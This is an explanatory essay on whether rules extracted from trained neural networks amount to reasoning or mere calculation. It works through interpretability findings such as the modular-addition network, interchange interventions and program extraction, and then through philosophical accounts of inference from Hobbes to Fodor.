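# Whether a rule extracted from a trained network counts as reasoning rather than calculation

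## What the question asks

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network learned to answer almost perfectly, even for pairs of numbers left out of its training. The researchers worked out the rule it uses, which is to turn each number into an angle, add the two angles and get the answer from the sum. One person might conclude that the network reasons about numbers, and another that it only calculates, as a pocket calculator does.

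The disagreement is partly about facts, since people can be wrong about what goes on inside a network. It is also about the word "reasoning", which philosophers define in incompatible ways. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) suspect that a good part of the debate over whether language models reason is a verbal dispute. Defining some terms clears up part of the confusion, but a real disagreement remains.

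### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a large piece of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. The weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are their activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with every input.

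Training sets a network's weights. A program runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. If the trained network follows a rule for the task, the rule resulted from these adjustments rather than from someone writing it in, and people have to discover it afterwards.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first of all to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that at the start records little more than which token it belongs to. Each layer reads from the vector, computes something and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021)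 calls this vector the residual stream and points out that, at any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A result that one layer writes there stays available to every later layer unless something removes it. It helps to picture the residual stream as a shared memory, as Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for each token the model could produce next.

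### Rules, calculation and reasoning

A rule is a general instruction that determines the output for every input of some kind. "If A and B, then C" is a rule, and so is a formula. A circuit is a set of parts inside a network that together carry out one identifiable job. The adding network has only one job, so its addition circuit is nearly the whole network, whereas a circuit in a large language model may be a very small fraction of the model.

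Computation, the broadest of the terms, is any process that turns inputs into outputs through a series of states. Philosophers have tried to narrow this definition because, read loosely enough, it implies that a rock warming in the sun computes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. The loose definition is enough here because both sides agree that a running network computes.

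Calculation is narrower than reasoning. To calculate is to carry out a fixed procedure on numbers or symbols without regard to what they stand for. The idea comes from office work. Before electronic machines, many thousands of people in business, government and research had the job title "computer" and worked by rote. A clerk might have known that the figures were insurance premiums, but this made no difference to the sums. Logicians later defined this kind of method more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the usual conditions: the method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it reaches its result in finitely many steps, a person could follow it with paper and pencil, and following it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

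Reasoning, or inference, is moving from some thoughts or representations (internal states that stand for something) to a conclusion because they support it. Someone who notices that the street is wet on only one side, and concludes that a sprinkler did it rather than rain, has reasoned. The main philosophical difficulty is what "because" and "support" require. Perhaps it is enough that a system is built to move reliably from premises to what follows from them. Or perhaps the reasoner has to see that the conclusion follows, or at least have states that mean something to it, for talk of support to make sense.

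### One process, several descriptions

A single process can have more than one true description. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. A description of the task states what problem the system solves and what would count as solving it. A description of the procedure gives the system's representations and the steps that transform them. A description of the hardware gives the parts that carry out those steps, which in a network are the units and weights. Marr's own example was a cash register. Anyone can tell that its task is addition without opening it, because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their goods are rung up in. Registers that share this task may use different procedures, and the same procedure may run on machines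 made of different materials.

In the case of the adding network, the task is to find the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The procedure takes a little more telling. Pick a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and represents b likewise. It then combines them by a trigonometric identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

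and by the matching identity for the sine, which together amount to turning through one angle and then through the other. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112 it works out cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely does this for five values of k at once and adds up the five cosines. The waves all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere, so the right answer gets the highest score. The fit is close but not exact: sums of such cosines account for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and when they deleted all the others it got slightly better. The hardware that does all this is a single transformer layer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units.

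Other networks manage the same task by other procedures, and checking their sums would not reveal which procedure each one uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which changing the training settings led networks to learn a different method, called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method just described. Some networks learned both. In two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the answer to something like a majority vote among frequencies.

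Arguments about reasoning often switch between levels of description. "It's only multiplying numbers" is a true remark about hardware, but it doesn't contradict a claim about the procedure, just as "it's only neurons firing" doesn't contradict the claim that somebody is doing long division. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) makes a similar point about mechanisms in general. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, each level nested in the one above, and they have no reason to treat the lowest as the most real.

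### Two confusions

Strictly speaking, an extracted rule does not reason, because a rule is a piece of writing. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) retells a Lewis Carroll story that makes this point. A tortoise accepts the premises A and B but declines to draw the conclusion Z. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept that if A and B are true, then Z is true, but the tortoise still does not conclude Z. This repeats, with the tortoise accepting one more principle each time and never drawing the conclusion. Harman adds that writing the principle as a rule of inference would not help, since the tortoise could accept the rule and still not conclude Z. The tortoise lacks a readiness to move from premises to conclusion, and no further sentence can supply it.

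In *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011), Harman separates the process of reasoning from its written product. Modus ponens is the logical rule that "A" and "if A then B" together imply "B". It does not determine what anyone should believe, since someone who accepts the premises and finds B absurd may do better to give up A. So if researchers found modus ponens in a network, the form of the rule would not settle whether the network reasons. That depends on what happens when the network carries the rule out. It also follows that carrying out a thoroughly illogical rule can still be reasoning, though poor reasoning, since people often reason badly.

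The other confusion comes from the word "rather" in "reasoning rather than calculation", which implies that a process can't be both. Everything a network does is computation, so if reasoning had to be something else, the answer would be no without examining any network. It might well be no for people too, because the computational theory of cognition, which many scientists of the mind accept, holds that human thinking is a kind of computation. The useful question is whether some computation is also reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. It is the argument that because developers train language models to predict tokens, the models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. But a system's training objective is not a full account of what the system does.

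The line between reasoning and other computation was hard to draw even before anyone applied the word "reasoning" to machines. When people form beliefs directly from what they see, they do a great deal of unconscious processing, and Harman admits that it is difficult to tell this processing from unconscious reasoning.

### Three questions that people run together

Suppose researchers announce that a network follows a certain rule, and a newspaper reports that the network can reason. At least three claims are in play:

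- the rule is in the network, and does not merely fit the network's answers;
- following that rule is reasoning;
- the thing that reasons is the network as a whole, and not only some part of it.

Whether the rule is in the network is mostly a question for experiment. A formula might fit a network's outputs even if the network doesn't compute it, just as Kepler's laws fit the paths of the planets although no planet calculates an ellipse. Comparing answers is therefore not enough, which is why Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies.

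Whether following the rule is reasoning is largely a philosophical question, and people who agree about every experiment can still answer it differently. Showing that a system contains a rule does not settle whether it reasons. A pocket calculator certainly contains a rule for addition, because engineers put it there, but hardly anyone thinks the calculator reasons.

Philosophers distinguish what a person does, such as making up her mind, from what happens in a part of her, such as her visual system detecting edges. According to Millière and Buckner, the more demanding accounts of reasoning treat it as something the whole person does when she changes her mind in the light of her other attitudes. Other accounts allow for inference in a subsystem. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for the adding network, which is little more than its circuit, but it can change whether a language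 model counts as reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 finding by G. Kim and colleagues that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, and that knowledge encoded elsewhere in the model can override this circuit when the argument conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. The circuit may then work correctly while the model still answers wrongly. Whether to say that the model reasoned but its other knowledge overrode the result, or that only a component did anything like reasoning, depends on what one takes the reasoner to be.

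### Right answers and how systems reach them

Success on a hard problem has not settled whether models reason. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Two months later, the researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* were still divided. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University greatly admired the result, but thinks such models do what he calls approximate retrieval, stitching together pieces that resemble the worked examples in their training data. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, and nearer to pattern matching.

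The two men agree that the proof is right. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it, so a correct proof doesn't settle whether the model reasoned. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute draws a comparison with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which works very well using statistical associations that nobody has spelled out. OpenAI released an account of the steps its model wrote on the way to the proof, but only as a rewritten summary, and several studies cast doubt on whether such steps reflect what happens inside a model. The label "reasoning model" isn't evidence that the model reasons, either. Quanta Magazine cites a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers liked to name parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believe the name. He advised them to call the part "G0034"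 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

A correct answer can mislead. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4, a model long since replaced by newer ones, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. Anyone who had tested it only on lists of 30 would have concluded that it could count.

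The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Solving an open problem is good evidence that a system isn't doing anything so crude, because there was no finished solution to look up. It is much weaker evidence against Kambhampati's hypothesis, because stitching existing pieces together can produce something new. The critics' evidence is also limited. Many of the failures they cite come from smaller models whose workings can be inspected, and everyone Quanta Magazine spoke to accepted that such findings may not carry over to the strongest systems, whose inner workings are trade secrets.

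Bubeck thinks it is more productive to ask what the models can do than to argue about how they do it. That is reasonable for a proof, which someone can check. Mitchell worries about uses where nobody can check the answer and trust has to depend on the system having reached it in the right way. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google would settle for a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. But it is also hard to tell from a record of correct answers whether a system will be reliable on untried cases, as the lists of 29 and 30 letters show.

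## How a rule is extracted and tested

Researchers look for the rule that a network follows in two main ways. They can run the network on many inputs, record the outputs, and fit a readable rule to the results, or they can read the rule from the network's weights and internal states. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the traditional names, "pedagogical" for methods that use only inputs and outputs and "decompositional" for methods that extract a rule from each unit and then combine the rules.

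Black-box methods work on any network, even one whose weights are secret, but the rule they produce only describes how outputs depend on inputs. Reading the weights can show the steps in between, though this is much harder because individual units rarely represent anything people have a word for.

### Measuring the fit

Zhou discusses four measures of an extracted rule. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rule gives the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which the rule gives the correct output. Consistency means that rules extracted after separate training sessions classify the test inputs the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

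A single unit can show how fidelity works. Suppose it has four inputs, each on or off, with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, and it fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 3.95. The first three weights are nearly equal and the threshold is a little under twice their size, so a natural guess is that the unit fires when at least two of the first three inputs are on. *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019) uses rules of this type, called M-of-N rules, to describe much larger networks.

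The unit has 16 possible inputs. When the first three are all on, the sum is at least 6.0 and the unit fires. When one or none of them is on, the sum is at most 2.2 and the unit doesn't fire. The first and second together give 4.0, and the first and third give 4.1, both of which are enough. The rule fails on one input, where the second and third are on and the other two are off. The sum is then 1.9 + 2.0 = 3.9, which is too low for the unit to fire, although the rule predicts that it will. The rule therefore matches the unit on 15 of 16 inputs, a fidelity of 93.75%.

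The miss shows that the unit is not really counting. In a counting rule, the first three inputs are interchangeable and the fourth has no effect. In this unit, the second and third inputs together are slightly too weak to make it fire, but turning on the fourth, despite its tiny weight, brings the sum to 4.0, which is enough. An exact rule is that the unit fires if the first input is on along with the second or third, or if the second, third and fourth are all on. This is more complicated than "two out of three", though for one unit the added complexity is small.

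The percentage also depends on the choice of test inputs. The same rule would have a measured fidelity of 100% if the test data never included the failing case, and 50% if that case made up half the data.

Increasing a rule's fidelity to a network can reduce its accuracy. Suppose the people who trained the unit wanted it to detect when at least two of the first three inputs are on. The counting rule is then 100% accurate, but the unit is right only 93.75% of the time. Changing the rule to match the unit exactly raises its fidelity to 100% and lowers its accuracy to 93.75%. Zhou points out that this conflict is unavoidable wherever a network makes a mistake, because a rule can't agree with both the network and the truth there.

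Zhou concludes that the field had confused two goals. People who want a good, readable classifier should judge a rule by its accuracy and can ignore fidelity. People who want to know how a network works should judge the rule by fidelity and be wary if it is more accurate than the network, because such a rule cannot fully describe what the network does. Fidelity is the measure that matters here, because whether a network reasons is a question about the network.

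Extracting rules unit by unit gets harder in deep networks, because errors in the rules for one layer carry over into the next. If ten rules with a fidelity of 93.75% ran in sequence, their errors were independent, and any error made the final result wrong, about 52% of the final results would match the network's. Odense searched for M-of-N rules in several deep networks and found that, in general, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate.

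### Early methods

In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described a way to prove that a rule holds for a network without exception. The method assigns each unit a validity interval, the range in which its activation must lie, and then uses the weights to narrow these ranges. To check a rule such as "if the input lies in this region, the answer is C", we assume that the input lies in the region and the answer is not C. If the ranges then contradict each other, no such input exists and the rule is proved. This kind of argument proves that the unit above fires whenever the first two inputs are on, since the sum must then lie between 4.0 and 6.1. It does not prove this for the second and third inputs, where the sum can be as low as 3.9.

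Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned to predict the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The rules were meant to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule set upper limits on two of the five angles and covered 17.1% of all possible configurations. About 11 rules covered half of them, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved and the rules near it had to be very specific. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has a compact and accurate set of rules.

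From the early 1990s, other researchers extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update an internal state after each item. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, see a resemblance between this work and recent discoveries of circuits in language models.

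In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe a system that automatically turns a recurrent network into a Python program. It looks for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups its internal states into clusters. It then searches for the simplest formulas that link the clusters to inputs and outputs, and writes them as code. In a network trained to add binary numbers, about ten thousand recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry, as in addition on paper.

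Michaud and colleagues' system produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but the system solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. This also avoids Zhou's dilemma, because a correct program necessarily agrees with a network that makes no mistakes.

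### Removing and swapping parts

A rule with perfect fidelity may still not describe how the network gets its answers, just as correct sums do not show which procedure an adding network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. To check the steps, researchers change the network's internal state during a run and see what happens to the output.

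*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and start again with a better one if it fails. To find candidate parts, they look for activations that vary with some quantity in the proposed rule. They often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the quantity from the activations. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the network may not use the information a probe finds.

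The simplest intervention is removal (ablation). Researchers set a part's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the network does. If it does no worse, either the task does not depend on that part or another part can take over. If performance collapses, the network needs the part, but researchers can't tell from removal alone what the part does, just as cutting a computer's power cable stops it from adding even though the cable does no addition.

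Swapping activations is more informative. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the part in question. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the part represents a certain quantity in the rule, the output should be what the rule gives when that quantity comes from the source and everything else comes from the base. Often neither input would produce this answer by itself, so the network is unlikely to get it right by accident.

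This procedure is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that come out as predicted is the interchange intervention accuracy. Let V be the quantity, b the base and s the source. Write N(b, V←s) for the network's answer after the swap, and R(b, V←s) for the answer the rule gives when its value of V comes from s. If there are n possible inputs, then

interchange intervention accuracy = (1/n²) Σ [N(b, V←s) = R(b, V←s)],

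where the sum runs over all n² pairs of b and s, and the bracket is worth 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they do not. With a large network researchers test a random sample of pairs.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes two inputs, x and y, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. One hidden unit computes 0.45x + 0.05y, the other computes 0.05x + 0.5y, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right, because the sum is 1.05 when both are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. The proposed rule is that one hidden unit represents whether x is true, the other represents whether y is true, and the output combines them.

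Suppose only y is true in the base and only x is true in the source, and we copy the first hidden unit's activation from the source into the base. According to the rule, the network now has "x is true" from the source and "y is true" from the base, so it should output "true". But it adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Each hidden unit also depends slightly on the other input, and the network reaches its threshold only when these small contributions are included. There are 16 swaps for each hidden unit, 32 in all, and 6 of them fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

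That figure makes the rule look better than it is. The rule predicts "true" for only 8 of the 32 swaps, and all 6 failures are among those 8. In the other two, the source and the base are the same input, so the swap changed nothing. Such percentages are easier to judge next to the score of a trivial system, and a network that always answered "false" would have scored 75%.

Geiger and colleagues then gave the network one more training step to make swaps produce the results the rule predicts. The score rose to 100%. The two versions of the network give the same answers to ordinary inputs, but only the retrained one carries out the steps of the rule.

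In larger networks, a quantity is rarely confined to particular units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the coordinates used to describe the activations and swaps values along the new axes. It treats a score below 100% as a degree of approximation, because perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in a network, uses the same measure of success.

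### The network that adds modulo 113

The best-known complete case is the network described earlier, which adds by turning numbers into angles. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

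The first clue to the rule was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves when the researchers plotted them against a and b. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the later parts of the network use five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The researchers then used the weights from the hidden units to the final scores to identify ten directions in the hidden layer, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. The values along these directions closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), where w = 2πk/113.

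The sum 100 + 20 shows how this gives an answer. For k = 14, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by 14/113 of a full circle. The number 100 therefore makes 1400/113 turns, which leaves its angle at 44/113 of a circle, or about 140.2°. The angle for 20 is 54/113 of a circle, or about 172.0°. The cosine identity then gives cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) = 0.672, which is the cosine of 98/113 of a circle. The number 7 has that angle, because 7 × 14 = 98.

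One frequency is not enough to pick out the right answer clearly, though. At k = 14, the number 15 is only 1/113 of a circle from the right answer, 7, so its cosine is 0.998, almost as high as the 1 for 7. The other frequencies separate the two numbers. The table gives cos(w(a + b − c)) for three possible answers c.

| k | c = 7 | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
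| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The network weights some frequencies more than others, but this doesn't affect which answer scores highest, since every wave peaks at 7.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is small when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

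| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted trigonometric formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the hidden units | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

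The network did worse than an even guess once the ten directions were removed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also raised the loss considerably, so each frequency matters separately. The account is not quite complete, because the remaining 79 hidden units fit the formulas less well. Whether some other rule would pass the same tests is a separate question.

The researchers also ran removal tests on versions of the network saved earlier in training. The angle method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before performance on new pairs suddenly improved. That improvement came as training removed what the network had memorized. For much of the time in between, anyone who looked only at the network's answers to new pairs would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

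### From transformers to code and rules

This analysis took a great deal of manual work on a very small network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to a similar network trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses of multiplication had found many frequencies in use, which suggested a different and less readable method. They found so many because researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 7 is the remainder of 3⁸ and 81 is 3⁴, so 7 × 81 has the same remainder as 3¹², which is 2. With the numbers listed by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network is doing the familiar addition of angles. When researchers fail to find a simple rule, the cause can therefore be their analysis rather than the network.

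Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automate the search for rules in ordinary small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and combining what they contain. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program. This program computes the same thing as the network if simplifying the network's normalization steps does no harm, but it can be extremely long. The method then deletes parts that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables with simple standard operations. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. The short program counts how often each character occurs and chooses the one with the highest count.

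Huang and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This is a looser fit than the counting rule for the single unit, which missed one input in 16. They trained their networks on inputs shorter than 50 items and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 items. On the algorithmic tasks, they could extract a program from the networks that worked on the longer inputs but not from those that failed. For recognizing simple artificial languages, extraction worked for 9 of the 14 languages on which the networks handled longer inputs, and for none of the 3 on which they failed. Huang and colleagues take the failed extractions as a sign that those networks rely on tangled shortcuts instead of a short program. This is plausible, but they admit that the method can miss a short program that exists.

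Another option is to design a network to be easy to read. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer in which each attention head learns to copy a number from one particular position and each small arithmetic unit works on only a few numbers, usually two. During training, the network's soft choices gradually become definite. A search program then finds a formula for each arithmetic unit, and the system assembles the pieces into Python. On tasks both systems can handle, it does about as well as Michaud and colleagues' system for recurrent networks. Because the readable structure comes partly from the design, the results are weak evidence of what ordinary transformers learn.

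Rules are much harder to extract from language models, and researchers usually describe parts of a model rather than the whole. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The rules predict when a feature, a recurring pattern in the activations, will be active. Some have the form "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'". Others suppress an outcome; for example, "Montreal" in the same position counts against "English". A few depend on whether one word occurs more often than another.

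Around 100 rules of the first form per feature were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. That is a lot of rules by Zhou's standard of comprehensibility. Friedman and colleagues also found suppressing rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. People who only look at texts that activate a feature can easily overlook these rules, because they keep the feature inactive.

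In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded which earlier words each attention head draws on, and had another language model write Python programs that reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They then tested the programs by substituting them for the heads. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in three language models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. With programs of the wrong type, it rose by over 1000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

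Hayes and colleagues also compared replacing heads with programs to deleting the heads. In one of the three models, TinyLlama, deletion did no more harm than replacement until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The first heads removed hardly mattered, so replacing one of them without damage is a weak test of the program. In GPT-2, the program that fitted a head best was nearly always one that the language model had written for a different head. A good fit shows that a program captures the head's pattern of attention, but the head may produce that pattern in some other way.

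Swaps can show more precisely what a part contributes. Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, gave language models small tables of people with their jobs and cities. In one run the model looks up Alice's job and outputs "doctor", and in another, with a different table, it looks up Bob's city. The researchers copied the internal state from the first run, at the point where the model has selected Alice's record, into the second. The output should be "doctor" if the state contained the answer itself, or "lawyer", Alice's job in the second table, if it contained both the person and the question. The models instead output "Lima", Alice's city in the second table. The state thus specifies whose record to read, and a later step supplies the field and fetches the value. The swap produced this result every time in versions of Qwen and Gemma, two families of language models, and 83% of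 the time in a version of Llama.

Chen and colleagues call the two steps SELECT and LOAD. They also extracted separate operations for loading, adding and comparing values, each from a different task, and chained them on a new task without further fitting. The chain got 81% of the answers right, against a reference score of 90%.

A network may be able to run an extracted operation without normally using it. To show the difference, Chen and colleagues built pairs of small transformers that behaved identically. In each pair, the later steps of one transformer used a certain internal value, while those of the other used a duplicate stored elsewhere. Changing the original value changed the answer as predicted in all 64 tests on the first kind of transformer and in none of the 64 on the second. Further experiments indicated that Qwen and Gemma do use the extracted states in their own computations.

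## The view that following the right kind of rule is reasoning

Suppose swaps and deletions have shown that a network carries out a certain rule. Some philosophers hold that the network is then reasoning, as long as the rule is of the right kind. On this view, reasoning is one kind of calculation, and the difficulty is saying which kind.

### From reckoning to symbol machines

The idea is much older than computers. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason "is nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. In his account, logicians add two names to make a statement, two statements to make a syllogism and many syllogisms to make a proof, and lawyers add laws to facts to find out who is in the wrong.

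Hobbes thought, however, that reckoning has to start from the settled meanings of words, so his reckoner is not quite the clerk who works without regard to what the figures stand for. He thought that people who take their conclusions on trust have beliefs but no knowledge, and he compared them to the head of a household who adds up the totals of his bills without asking how anyone arrived at them or what he is paying for.

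The philosopher and mathematician Leibniz, in *The True Method*, probably written in 1677, came closer to the modern view. He noticed that mathematicians check their work on symbols rather than on the things the symbols stand for. They can test whether 1,677 × 365 = 612,105 by casting out nines, without counting out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. This method replaces each number by the sum of its digits until a single digit is left. 1,677 becomes 3 and 365 becomes 5, their product 15 becomes 6, and 612,105 also becomes 6. A mismatch would have proved an error, but a match doesn't prove the answer right, since 612,150 would pass too. Leibniz wanted symbols as exact as numerals for every kind of thought, so that people who disagreed about law or medicine could say "Let us calculate, sir" and settle the matter with pen and ink. He added that the calculation could only draw out what the available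 facts already supported.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes a problem that held the idea back for three centuries. Applying a rule of reason correctly seems to depend on what the thoughts mean. That suggests someone inside the head who understands them, but then this inner person's thinking needs explaining too. Formal systems avoid this problem. Like a board game, a formal system has tokens, a starting position and a list of permitted moves, and whether a move is permitted never depends on what the tokens mean. People can still give the tokens meanings, and some rules are then truth-preserving, meaning they never lead from true tokens to a false one.

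Modus ponens is such a rule. It lets a player with the tokens "A" and "if A then B" add "B". On the logician's usual reading, "if A then B" is false when A is true and B is false, so whenever both starting tokens are true, B is true as well, whatever A and B are about. Haugeland writes that if the rules are chosen well, "the semantics will take care of itself". A machine that can detect only the shapes of tokens can apply modus ponens and never derive a false token from true ones.

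Jerry Fodor turned this into an account of human thought. *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind* (Kuczynski, 2006) sets out Fodor's argument in order to attack it. Brains obey the laws of physics, which have nothing to do with good reasoning, yet people's thoughts mostly follow one another sensibly. If the brain contains symbols with physical shapes, and is arranged so that "P" and "if P then Q" together cause "Q", then physics alone will produce a logical sequence of thoughts. Such a process can get unaided from "Fred is an elephant" to "Fred is an elephant or an aardvark", but it cannot distinguish the step to "Fred is an animal" from the step to "Fred is a smoker", because the two have the same form.

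Kuczynski objects that Fodor's argument confuses two senses of "form", the physical shape of a symbol and its grammatical role. In a language that used the word "or" to mean "and", inferring "elephant or aardvark" from "elephant" would be a mistake, although every shape would be the same. He is right that shape alone does not determine a symbol's role. A defender of Fodor can answer that the machinery determines it, by processing one shape as "or" requires and another as "and" requires. It is also disputed whether processing a symbol in the right way is enough to give it a meaning.

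Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the boldest version of this view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that builds and alters structures of symbols, and proposed that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for having the means of general intelligence. They presented this as a hypothesis that, like the germ theory of disease, had to be tested by experiment and could turn out to be false.

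### Bare inferential transitions

People often infer badly, so an inference need not preserve truth. A thought can also follow logically from another without being inferred from it, if it came to mind for some unrelated reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, therefore ask what kind of mental step inference is, and leave aside whether the step justifies its conclusion.

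They start by contrasting inference with association, a link by which one thought simply activates another. Arguments don't break an association, but it fades when one of the two things keeps turning up without the other. Inferences respond to evidence. For example, people who learn that bananas are red, and that every yellow one they saw was part of a prank, will stop concluding that the next banana will be yellow.

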